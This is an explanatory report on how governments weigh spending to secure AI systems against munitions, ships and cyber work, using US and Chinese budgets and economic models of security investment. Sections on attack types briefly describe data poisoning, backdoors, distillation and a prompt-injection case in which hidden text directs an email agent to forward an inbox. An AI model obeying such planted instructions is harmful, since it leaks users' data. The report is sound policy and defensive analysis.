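# Weighing the security of AI systems against other national security priorities

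## What is AI system security, and what does it compete with?

A government with limited money, skilled people and time has to decide how much of each to devote to protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The money could instead buy missiles or ships, and the engineers could defend ordinary government networks or break into a rival's. While a ministry tests an AI tool, its staff have to work without it. The choice is becoming more urgent. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, judge that AI is entering economic, governmental and national security work faster than the institutions responsible for securing it are adapting. Most of the team work at RAND, a US research institute, or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI laboratories.

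Private companies own much of the AI in question, so a state can subsidize its security, provide help from its intelligence services, or require the companies to pay. Gekker and colleagues doubt that companies will buy the strongest protection on their own, because they would bear the cost while most of the benefit would go to the country as a whole.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in defence and intelligence, defines AI security as "the application of appropriate protection mechanisms across the AI technology stack" to keep AI systems confidential, intact and available at every stage of their life. The stack includes chips, servers, cloud services, data, models and the applications that people use. The definition mentions no particular attacker or weapon, so it covers the bombing of a data centre as well as the theft of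 a password. The hard part is deciding how much protection is "appropriate", which depends on what else the money, people and time could do.

US documents from the autumn of 2026 onwards often say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to change the term that September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. The definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. It would not be sensible to protect all of these systems equally, since they range from programs that sort satellite photographs to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time.

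### What there is to protect

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or a question into an answer. During training, computers process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce outputs from new inputs.

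AI models are rarely used alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an "AI system" as one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or a filter that blocks certain content. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. Each added component or tool enlarges the attack surface, the set of points at which an adversary could steal, alter or disable the system.

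Security failures are normally classed as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and these losses are quite different from one another.

- **Confidentiality.** A foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model. The owner still has the model and nothing stops working, so the owner may not notice for a long time. The rival can now run the model too.
- **Integrity.** An army uses a model to pick out military vehicles in drone video. An attacker alters the model so that it misses any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on the roof. The model still passes its routine tests, because the test images contain no such pattern.
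- **Availability.** A power failure, a cyber attack or a drone strike takes a data centre offline. Staff who relied on the models there go back to doing the work by hand, or leave it undone.

A system may need only some of this protection. For example, an agency that uses an open-weight model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, because anyone can download them. It still has to make sure that its own copy is unaltered and keeps running, and it may need to protect secret data that passes through the model.

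Some attacks don't require a break-in. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A rival can do this by sending questions through the service that paying customers use, so better protection of the weights doesn't prevent it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes a broader category, model extraction, which covers attempts to reproduce either a proprietary model's behavior or its parameters.

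Data poisoning means planting material in a model's data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may plant it in the training data or in reference data, such as documents that a system searches before it answers. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes a similarly broad definition to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the technical standards in this field.

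Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text or files that an AI system processes, so that the system does what the attacker wants. For example, if an AI agent sorts an official's email, an attacker could send a message with instructions to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, written in white text on a white background so that the official can't see them. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's catalogue of attacks lists both this indirect kind and direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the system.

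Data poisoning and prompt injection require different repairs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies the poisoning of training data as persistent, because it changes the model itself, and prompt injection as transient, because it does not. Removing a poisoned behaviour may require retraining the model, whereas an injected instruction usually stops having an effect once the text is removed. The harm can outlast the instruction, for example if an agent has already forwarded an inbox.

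Command and control means the people, networks and software through which commanders understand a battle and direct their forces. It is broader than the chain of command, which is the line of people with authority to give orders. Kinetic force is physical force, such as strikes by missiles, drones or bombs, while a cyber attack works through computers and networks to steal, change or disable something. A command post loses the same AI service whether malicious code or an explosion disables its data centre, but its defenders need software patches to guard against the first and air defence to guard against the second.

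### Three activities that share a name

Discussions of "AI security" often conflate three activities that cost different amounts and protect different things. NIST distinguished them in December 2025 in a draft guide for organisations.

Securing AI systems means protecting the AI itself, for instance by restricting access to weights or checking where training data came from. AI-enabled cyber defence uses AI to protect something else. A power company might protect the grid by using a model to watch its network traffic for intruders. Thwarting AI-enabled attacks means preparing for adversaries who use AI to find flaws in software or to write convincing fake messages. A hospital needs that preparation even if it has never installed an AI system.

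The activities overlap. The power company's model is itself an AI system, and an attacker who poisons the reference material it relies on may be able to evade detection. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection* addresses this kind of target. Spending on AI for network defence therefore creates another system to secure, so a budget that counts only the tool's purchase price will understate its full cost.

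There is still no settled scheme for keeping the accounts separate. NIST's page for the guide, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the draft as under review after three working sessions in the spring of 2026. Experts also use the terms differently. Gekker and colleagues use "AI security" for all three activities and for containing AI agents that might turn against the organisation running them. They note that other people use the phrase for the effects of advanced AI on national security in general, and they list a shared vocabulary among the ten most cost-effective improvements the field could make.

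Official texts can cause the same confusion. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". On its own, the phrase could mean AI that finds flaws in ordinary software or methods that find flaws in AI, which would belong in different parts of a budget. "AI system security" is narrower and less ambiguous. It covers the protection of AI systems, from chips and data to models and applications, but not the use of AI to protect other things.

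### The competing priorities

AI system security competes with at least seven other uses of a state's resources. They do not all draw on the same resource.

| Priority | What the state gets | Main resource in contention |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | Missiles, shells, bombs and drones, for use or for stockpiles | Money |
| Ships | Forces at sea, with decades of service from each hull | Money |
| Missile defence | Sensors and interceptors against missiles and drones | Money |
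| Nuclear forces | Warheads and the submarines, missiles and aircraft that carry them, to deter the gravest attacks | Money |
| Offensive cyber operations | Access to rivals' networks for spying or sabotage | Skilled people |
| Ordinary network security | Protection for government, military and infrastructure computers, with or without AI | Skilled people and money |
| Speed of AI adoption | Earlier use of more capable tools | Time |

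Weapons compete with AI security mainly for money. Cancelling a frigate frees funds long before it produces any security engineers, because shipyard welders cannot audit an AI model. Cyber work competes for the same people, because those who can break into a well-defended network are the best able to test an AI laboratory's defences. In the same week of June 2026, the executive order widened the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, and NSPM-11 directed agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for technical AI talent. A larger budget will not quickly relieve a shortage of such specialists, because agencies that bid against each other mostly move the same people around.

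Some of these priorities compete less than the table suggests. An intruder who wants a model's weights may well start with an employee's laptop or an unpatched server, which ordinary network security already covers. Gekker and colleagues advise building on existing information security and developing new methods only where AI brings new risks. Missile defence can also protect a data centre if commanders place it there, but they must then leave something else uncovered, so the competition is over coverage rather than money.

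Unlike the other priorities, speed of adoption conflicts with security mainly because security measures take time. Before an agency can trust a model with secret material, someone has to test it, vet the people who maintain it and install it on a protected network. Developers may release a better model in the meantime, leaving staff with a secure tool that is worse than the ones rivals and the public are using.

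Commentators disagree about how the United States has struck this balance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 shifts the priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defends the directive against critics, arguing that it gives extensive attention to security and resilience. Both readings have support in the text. The White House asks for frontier models "without delay" and also for rigorous testing. It gives agencies the same 120 days to speed up procurement and to draft a strategy for assurance, meaning the testing and evidence that a system works as intended, including under attack. The directive does not state whether speed or testing takes priority when a test runs late.

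Better security may speed up the adoption of some AI systems rather than delay it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the risks of AI agents as a leading bottleneck to their adoption. Survey evidence makes this effect look smaller, because many organisations seem willing to use AI tools without checking their security. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. The survey covers organisations in general, and an intelligence agency may well be more hesitant because it has secrets to protect.

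OODA Loop argues that AI models should get the same level of attention as classified weapons systems. That is a reasonable starting point for the weights of a frontier model that a rival badly wants, but applying it to everything that US law calls AI would overwhelm security specialists and stall adoption. It is more useful to ask which protections each system should get and which other priorities would have to go without as a result.

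Gekker and colleagues gathered views from more than 20 experts on which AI security measures were most important and which were most cost-effective, counting organisational difficulty as well as money. Only two measures made both top tens: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. The most cost-effective measure was a curated public collection of security tools and guidance, which a small team could start. Tamper-resistant hardware for guarding weights ranked among the most important measures but not among the ten most cost-effective. The panel was small, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. The experts also compared these measures only with one another, so the rankings don't show whether any of them deserves money that would otherwise buy interceptors or frigates.

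## How much do the United States and China spend on cyber defence and on conventional forces?

Governments implicitly weigh cyber defence against conventional forces when they write their annual budgets. The United States publishes enough detail to show roughly how it divides its spending between them, but China publishes far less.

For fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for national defence. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, would get $1.45 trillion of that, according to the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Most of the rest would go to the Department of Energy, which makes the nuclear warheads.

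The Pentagon wants about $20.5 billion for its "cyberspace activities" budget category. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that $12.1 billion of this would go to cybersecurity, $7.7 billion to cyber operations, including offensive ones, and $633 million to research. The cybersecurity money would cover the security of weapons, infrastructure and supply chains, as well as newer encryption and "zero trust" networks, which keep checking users and devices after they have logged in.

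| Use | Request ($ billion) | Share of $1.45 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | 71.4 | 4.9% |
| Missile defence outside Golden Dome | 67.9 | 4.7% |
| New ships | 65.8 | 4.5% |
| AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| Drones and counter-drone work | 53.6 | 3.7% |
| Critical munitions | 52.9 | 3.6% |
| Barracks | 21.5 | 1.5% |
| Cyberspace activities | 20.5 | 1.4% |
| *of which cybersecurity* | *12.1* | *0.8%* |
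| Golden Dome | 17.9 | 1.2% |

The figure for ships comes from the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a briefing on the same request. Golden Dome is a planned shield against missiles aimed at the United States, with some of its sensors and interceptors in space. Some categories overlap because an interceptor can count as both a munition and missile defence.

Nuclear forces would get about three and a half times as much as everything cyber, and ships more than three times as much. Even barracks would get slightly more than everything cyber. The Pentagon wants $10.2 billion just to build new ones, compared with $7.7 billion for cyber operations. The comparison with barracks is a little unfair, because much of the barracks money would clear a backlog of repairs, whereas cyber costs recur every year. Cyber's share may also be small because software and salaries cost less than submarines,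 so whether 1.4 per cent is too little depends on what a dollar buys in each case.

The $20.5 billion also understates total US spending on cyber defence. Civilian agencies would spend another $12.2 billion on cybersecurity, according to GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026). Private companies, including the AI developers, pay for most of their own protection.

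### Did cyber gain or lose ground?

The cyber request rose by 36 per cent, from about $15.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The previous year's rise was 4.1 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. The Pentagon's total grew faster, by 44 per cent according to the overview book and about 42 per cent according to the briefing. On either figure, cyber's share fell from roughly 1.5 to 1.4 per cent. Keeping the old share would have taken about $21.7 billion.

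This decline comes entirely from $350 billion that Congress may never provide. The rest of the request is $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress votes on each year. The $350 billion is "mandatory" money, a term that usually covers programmes such as pensions that pay out automatically, but here means a one-off sum provided in a separate law. The administration wants to obtain it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need.

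The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $350 billion among eight headings, none of which is cyber. Nearly all the cyber money therefore seems to be in the annual budget, which would grow by only 28 per cent. If nearly all of it was in the annual budget a year earlier too, cyber's share of that budget would rise slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.9 per cent.

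US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, would get $4.1 billion of the $7.7 billion for operations. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told a House hearing that the Pentagon was investing in cyber staff to deepen their skills rather than simply expand the force. MeriTalk reports that Representative Pat Fallon asked at the same hearing why the request did not do more for a plan to build expertise in fields including AI.

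### Money for AI, and for securing it

The request for AI and joint command and control is nearly three times the whole cyber request. Joint command and control is an effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services. The Department of War lists four main parts:

- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", mostly large-scale computing infrastructure.
- $6.8 billion to build AI tools into existing equipment and office work.
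- $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network.
- $2.2 billion for AI research and development.

None of these descriptions mentions protecting the systems. The overview of the one-off request gives more detail on the $46 billion. Officials want to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with shared infrastructure, including regional computing centres at home and abroad and container-sized units for the field. The government would own some of this infrastructure, and contractors would own and run other parts. Each overseas site, field unit and contractor adds to the attack surface, but the overview does not discuss security or give a sum for it.

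Money for AI security could still be included elsewhere in the budget. A contractor may include it in the price of a data centre, and some of the $12.1 billion for cybersecurity will presumably protect networks that AI systems use. The drone request includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone defences, which would extend protection to more than 250 sites, some of which could house AI hardware. There is also $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified. The lack of a published budget line therefore doesn't prove that security will go unfunded, but it makes the spending hard for outsiders to check and easy for a programme manager to cut when construction runs over budget.

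The government's June 2026 directives on AI had a similar problem. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that the White House followed them with an emergency budget request that had no dedicated money for the AI software they call for. The request was largely a response to the war with Iran and included $21 billion to replenish munitions. The closest item to AI security was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military and would benefit from such funding, as Lackey acknowledges.

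In 2019 Jason Matheny, then head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that less than 1 per cent of spending on AI went to its security. The estimate predates ChatGPT by three years and is now mainly of historical interest. The fiscal 2027 figures don't provide an update because they do not separate security from other spending. For scale, 1 per cent of the $46 billion would be $460 million.

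The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small agency within NIST, tests advanced AI models for the US government and develops standards for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put CAISI's funding at about $15 million in fiscal 2026 and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. That work includes checking whether foreign models contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger, and measuring how well models withstand attack.

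IFP estimated the staff each task needs, at about $350,000 a year per technical employee including overheads, then added computing, contracts and support staff. A minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but IFP notes that officials prepared this request before the spring release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyber attacks on their own.

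The full $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter. IFP uses the "flyaway" cost, which covers the aircraft but not its spare parts or support. Buying one fewer might save more than that. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists five extra F-35As at $704 million, or about $141 million each. The Pentagon asked for 85 F-35s of all types in fiscal 2027, so one fewer would cut its request by about 1%.

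This is a good argument that CAISI is cheap, but it doesn't show how much security the money would buy. CAISI tests models and writes guidance, but doesn't protect anyone's model weights. Cancelling a fighter wouldn't directly fund CAISI, because Congress pays for it through the Commerce Department's budget. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's AI testing institute as a share of government spending. That comparison is weaker, since testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the government.

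### Why one-off money suits security badly

The $46 billion for the AI arsenal and the $53.6 billion for drones would both come entirely from the one-off $350 billion. One-off money suits things that a government buys once, such as a data centre's reinforced walls and tamper-resistant hardware. Adding these during construction is usually cheaper than rebuilding later.

Most security work is ongoing, such as watching the network every night, installing patches, vetting new staff and retesting models after each update. If Congress built the arsenal with one-off money and added nothing to the annual budget, the Pentagon would have to pay for this work from its existing cybersecurity budget or leave some of it undone. The Pentagon describes the arsenal as a multi-year investment, so the money could last beyond the first year, but the guards and analysts would still need salaries after it ran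 out.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes a similar case about weapons. The administration asked for $43.4 billion in one-time funding to begin multi-year munitions contracts. The committee calls this "at best, a contradiction in terms", since manufacturers will not expand a factory for a single payment.

The committee also objects that when Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap law, that law extends annual funding but not programmes funded through reconciliation. It adds that one-off money can be slow to use. Congress passed the previous package in 2025, and almost a year later the government had committed only half of it.

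The committee has a stake in this argument because it controls annual appropriations. The Congressional Research Service explains that the armed services committees write the defence provisions in reconciliation. Still, the argument seems even stronger for security than for munitions, because missiles remain in stock after their funding ends, while a monitoring team stops work.

### What Congress has done so far

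Congress handles defence spending in two steps. An authorisation act sets policy and recommends sums, and appropriations acts then provide the money. By 8 December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not finished either step.

That day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated authorisation text, based on a bill the House passed in July and one the committee approved in June. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House version totals $1.15 trillion, the same as the request without the $350 billion. The two chambers still disagreed about whether to pass the authorisation separately or combine it with other legislation.

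Congress had kept the government running with a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. In *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee announced a replacement that would provide full-year funding for only two of the twelve regular spending bills, one of which covers military construction and veterans. The Pentagon's main budget would stay on stopgap funding until 19 March 2027, according to Smith's *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026).

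Stopgap laws generally hold spending at its current level. If the House bill passed, the Pentagon's 36 per cent increase for cyber and the increase for CAISI would therefore have to wait for almost half the fiscal year, unless Congress granted an exception. Any new barracks funded by the construction bill could go ahead sooner.

The $350 billion faces more difficulty in Congress. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence in their July plan, and that the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections. President Trump then urged senators to pass the full sum before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes the full $1.5 trillion as a long shot, and some Pentagon officials are reportedly working on a smaller budget.

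If the package fails, the AI arsenal and the drone programme will need another source of funding. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered no backup plan when a lawmaker asked how the Pentagon would then pay for the drones. Golden Dome depends on the package almost as much. House Appropriations Committee Democrats note that the House spending bill includes the $398 million requested for it in annual funding but not the $17.1 billion requested in one-off funding.

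Senate appropriators responded by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-off requests into the annual budget. They put $40.6 billion into new multi-year munitions contracts and $9.4 billion into Golden Dome, and added 25 F-35s, a second destroyer and about $5 billion for drone and counter-drone programmes. In all, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $92 billion more than the annual request for its chosen areas. Its overall total is almost identical to the request, so it had to find the money elsewhere, partly by paying for several large ships in instalments.

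The committee's list of areas that deserve the extra $92 billion includes neither cyber nor AI security, though the committee says the list is incomplete. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a summary of the authorisation bill, emphasises weapons factories, depleted stockpiles, pay, nuclear deterrence and missile defence.

The war with Iran probably explains much of this. US forces fired large numbers of missiles in 2026, and Mesa cites a Congressional Research Service finding of "strategic inventory shortfalls". A missile shortage is easy to measure and describe to voters, whereas the theft of an AI model can go unnoticed.

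### What is known about China

China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $246 billion, for 2025, up 7.2 per cent. The Pentagon had $862 billion in fiscal 2025, three and a half times as much, but the true gap is narrower. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's military spending in 2024 at $314 billion, and the Pentagon estimated it at $330 billion to $450 billion. Outside estimates are higher because they include items, such as some military research, that the estimators believe the official figure omits. Chinese officials deny hiding any spending. Converting yuan to dollars at market rates also understates what China can buy, because soldiers and engineers cost less there.

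None of these totals shows how much goes to cyber defence. China's 2019 defence white paper divided military spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. A cyber unit's salaries would fall under personnel and its computers under equipment, along with those of the infantry and the navy.

The structure of China's military is more informative about its cyber defence than its published budget is. In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since 2015, and moved its cyber work to a new Cyberspace Force. The defence ministry said the new force would defend the country's networks and counter intrusions, but foreign analysts expect it to conduct attacks as well. A separate Information Support Force builds and protects the networks that connect the rest of the military, which are important for command and control.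 Both forces answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. China does not publish a budget for either force, or for securing its military AI.

Even a complete Chinese military budget would leave out a lot of the country's spending on hacking. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service with a secret budget, is responsible for much of China's hacking, and government bodies also hire private companies. In February 2024 someone leaked files from one of these contractors, i-Soon, whose customers included police and intelligence agencies. The files revealed a few contract prices, but nothing close to a national total.

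## How can planners compare a dollar of cyber defence with a dollar of weapons?

Economists usually compare the last dollar spent on each use rather than the totals. Suppose the last $1 billion that a country spent on interceptors cut its expected loss (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) by $2 billion, while the last $1 billion it spent on network defence cut it by $3 billion. Moving $1 billion from interceptors to networks would then cut expected loss by about another $1 billion. Each further move helps less, because planners do the most useful things first. They should stop when the last dollar spent on each use reduces expected loss by the same amount.

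Under this rule, the greater importance of nuclear forces isn't an argument against cyber spending, because they may matter far more in total while one more warhead adds very little. It is hard to work out what the last dollar adds, and planners need some model of how defences work to do it. The numbers in the four models below are invented, except where a source is given. They are meant to illustrate the reasoning, not to recommend what any country should spend.

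### What the owner of a system should spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model. An owner who spends an extra amount *z* on security lowers the probability of a successful attack to S(*z*), and each further dollar lowers it by less. If a successful attack would cost L, the owner should choose *z* to minimise S(*z*)L + *z*, the remaining expected loss plus the extra spending.

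Suppose an AI company is sure that a rival will try to steal its best model, and that the theft would cost it $10 billion. With *z* in billions of dollars, let the chance of success be:

S(*z*) = 0.3 / (4*z* + 1)

If the company adds no security, the rival has a 30 per cent chance and the expected loss is $3 billion. The first $250 million halves the chance to 15 per cent, but the next $250 million only lowers it to 10 per cent. The last dollar of security prevents one dollar of expected loss when 12/(4*z* + 1)² = 1, which gives a *z* of about $0.62 billion. The rival's chance is then just under 9 per cent, and expected loss and security together cost the company $1.48 billion instead of $3 billion. Each further dollar of security would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

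Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without extra security. In this example the cap is $1.10 billion. For the simplest functions, including the one used here, they give a tighter cap of 25 per cent, or $0.75 billion.

They also found that the most exposed asset isn't always the best one to protect. In their second family, an extremely vulnerable asset is so expensive to secure that the owner should spend nothing on it. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, protection is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach starts between about 10 and 70 per cent. Something similar could happen with an AI model whose abilities rivals can already copy through distillation, because securing the weights would then keep much less from them.

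### The gap between private and national loss

The company in this example counts only its own $10 billion loss. If the theft would cost the rest of the country another $20 billion, perhaps because a hostile army would use the model, the national loss is $30 billion and the best *z* for the country is $1.25 billion. The company would spend only half of that. Spending the missing $0.63 billion would reduce the country's expected loss by $1.10 billion.

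*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) puts a limit on this gap. Counting losses to outsiders raises the best level of spending by no more than 37 per cent of those expected losses. Here that limit is $2.2 billion, well above the actual gap. The White House Council of Economic Advisers calls the same problem "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), and warns that attacks on critical infrastructure companies may do especially large damage to the wider economy.

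The gap can be much wider when security requires a large initial investment. Gordon and Loeb assume that an owner already has some protection and that any extra dollar adds to it. Suppose instead that the company must first pay $2 billion for a secure facility, without which no other spending works. Its lowest total cost with the facility would be $3.48 billion, more than the $3 billion it expects to lose by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The country would still want the facility, because it would cut the national cost from $9 billion to $4.75 billion. In this example, at any fixed cost between about $1.5 billion and $6.25 billion, the company would not build the facility even though the country would benefit. A government could require the facility or pay for it, but a small subsidy for guards and software would not help.

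### Why a state can't just apply the 37 per cent cap

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a risk-neutral owner, who would be indifferent between losing $1 billion for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion. That is reasonable for a company with many small risks. A government that might lose a war should be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk, so 37 per cent of the average loss is not a safe ceiling on its security spending.

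The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding them, and *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based on such models, reports that estimating them for real cases is still difficult. The answer depends on them. If the rival's initial chance were 10 per cent instead of 30, the company should spend $0.25 billion, and if it were 60 per cent, the company should spend $0.97 billion. Two competent analysts could easily choose probabilities that far apart for an attack that has never happened.

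The model also covers a single period with fixed technology, so it leaves out the value of paying now to keep the option of securing a system later. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extends it to several periods. In the extended model, the best level of spending can fall when technology may shift. This seems relevant to AI, where an expensive monitoring tool may be obsolete within a year, though an attack could come before a better tool is available.

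Finally, Gordon and Loeb say that their model does not show how to divide money between information security and the protection of other assets. A defence ministry has to make that decision while an opponent is watching.

### When the attacker chooses the target

A rival can study the defences and strike where they are weakest, so the probability of an attack depends on what the defender builds. The analysis so far has treated that probability as fixed. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) worked out how a defender should divide its resources against such an opponent. The paper is about terrorism, but a state protecting laboratories and command posts faces the same problem.

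Suppose a country has two sites, worth 9 and 3 to it, and four units of defence to divide between them. An attack on a site with *r* units succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *r*). A rival sees the allocation and attacks the site where it expects to do more damage.

| Units at the larger site | Units at the smaller site | Expected loss if the rival attacks the larger site | Expected loss if it attacks the smaller site | What the rival can achieve |
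|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the planner splits the budget evenly, the rival attacks the larger site, for an expected gain of 3. If the planner spends everything on the larger site, the rival attacks the smaller one and its expected gain is still 3. The best allocation is 3.5 to the larger site and 0.5 to the smaller, which reduces the rival's expected gain to 2 at either site. A planner who assumed that attacks were random, and equally likely at each site, would choose roughly 2.8 and 1.2. That allocation would be right for floods, but it would give a rival who can choose its target an expected gain of 2.4.

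Under the best allocation, the country's expected loss is 2 at both sites, so it doesn't need to know which one the rival prefers. It still has to estimate what each site is worth to it and how well its defences work, and those estimates can be wrong.

The two "sites" could also be two ways of attacking the same target. If a rival can disable a data centre with either malicious code or drones, and the software is perfectly secure, the rival will just use drones. How a dollar of cyber defence compares with a dollar of air defence therefore depends on which attack is currently easier, and that changes as planners shift money between the two defences.

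Some measures protect every site at once. Powell's analysis includes border defence and intelligence, and the equivalents for AI systems might be counter-intelligence or a fix for software that many organisations use. In the example, giving up one of the four units would raise the rival's best result from 2 to 2.4. Spending that unit on a shared measure is worthwhile if it stops more than one in six attacks, whichever site is attacked. This is an argument for sharing threat information, which Gekker and colleagues' experts also rated highly.

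In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender that knows one of its sites is weak when the attacker does not. Strengthening the site reduces the damage an attack would do, but a sudden increase in spending may also reveal the weakness. A public budget line for a particular laboratory could reveal a weakness in the same way, which is one reason for governments to publish totals and classify the details.

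Adding a thinking opponent to the Gordon-Loeb model also changes its results. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that following the 2002 model generally leads to too little spending, and that a rational defender may spend as much as the entire potential loss. The best level of spending can also jump from nothing to "all in" as the system's initial vulnerability changes. One plausible explanation is that an attacker gives up once spending passes a certain threshold, so spending less than that achieves little.

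### When weapons depend on cyber defence

Cyber defence and weapons compete for money, but once bought they may be either substitutes or complements. Two things are substitutes if having more of one makes an extra unit of the other less useful, and complements if it makes an extra unit more useful. Spare radios and paper maps are partly substitutes for network security, because a brigade that can fight without its network loses less when the network fails. A long-range missile and the security of its targeting network are complements, because the missile is of little use if an intruder can change the coordinates, and the secure network is of little use without missiles.

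A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a country spends *c* per cent of its defence budget on cyber defence and the rest on weapons, and that the share of its weapons that work in a war is *c*/(*c* + *a*). The quantity *a* is the cyber share at which half the force works. The value of the force is then:

(100 − *c*) × *c*/(*c* + *a*)

Spending more of a fixed budget on cyber defence buys fewer weapons, but a larger share of them work. The percentage that gives the most working weapons is −*a* + √(*a*² + 100*a*), where *a* is the percentage spent on cyber defence at which half the weapons work. If *a* is 1, the country should spend 9.0 per cent on cyber defence. If *a* is 0.02, it should spend 1.4 per cent.

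The second answer happens to match the actual US share, which includes offensive operations, but only because of the value of *a* used to produce it. In a budget of $1.45 trillion, 0.02 per cent is about $290 million and 1 per cent is $14.5 billion. The present share would be about right if $290 million of cyber defence could keep half of US forces working, and far too low if it took $14.5 billion, but nobody has measured which figure is closer.

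Planners who can't measure *a* can still ask which mistake would be worse.

| Share spent on cyber defence | Force value if *a* is 0.02 | Force value if *a* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 97.2 | 57.5 |
| 5% | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| 9% | 90.8 | 81.9 |

Spending 9 per cent on cyber defence when 1.4 per cent would have been enough wastes about 6 points of force, while spending 1.4 per cent when the country needed 9 loses 24 points. A share of 5 per cent comes within 3 points of the best result in both cases. This is a decent argument for leaning towards more cyber defence than the best guess suggests, but I would not put much weight on the 5 per cent figure, since it depends on an invented formula and two invented values.

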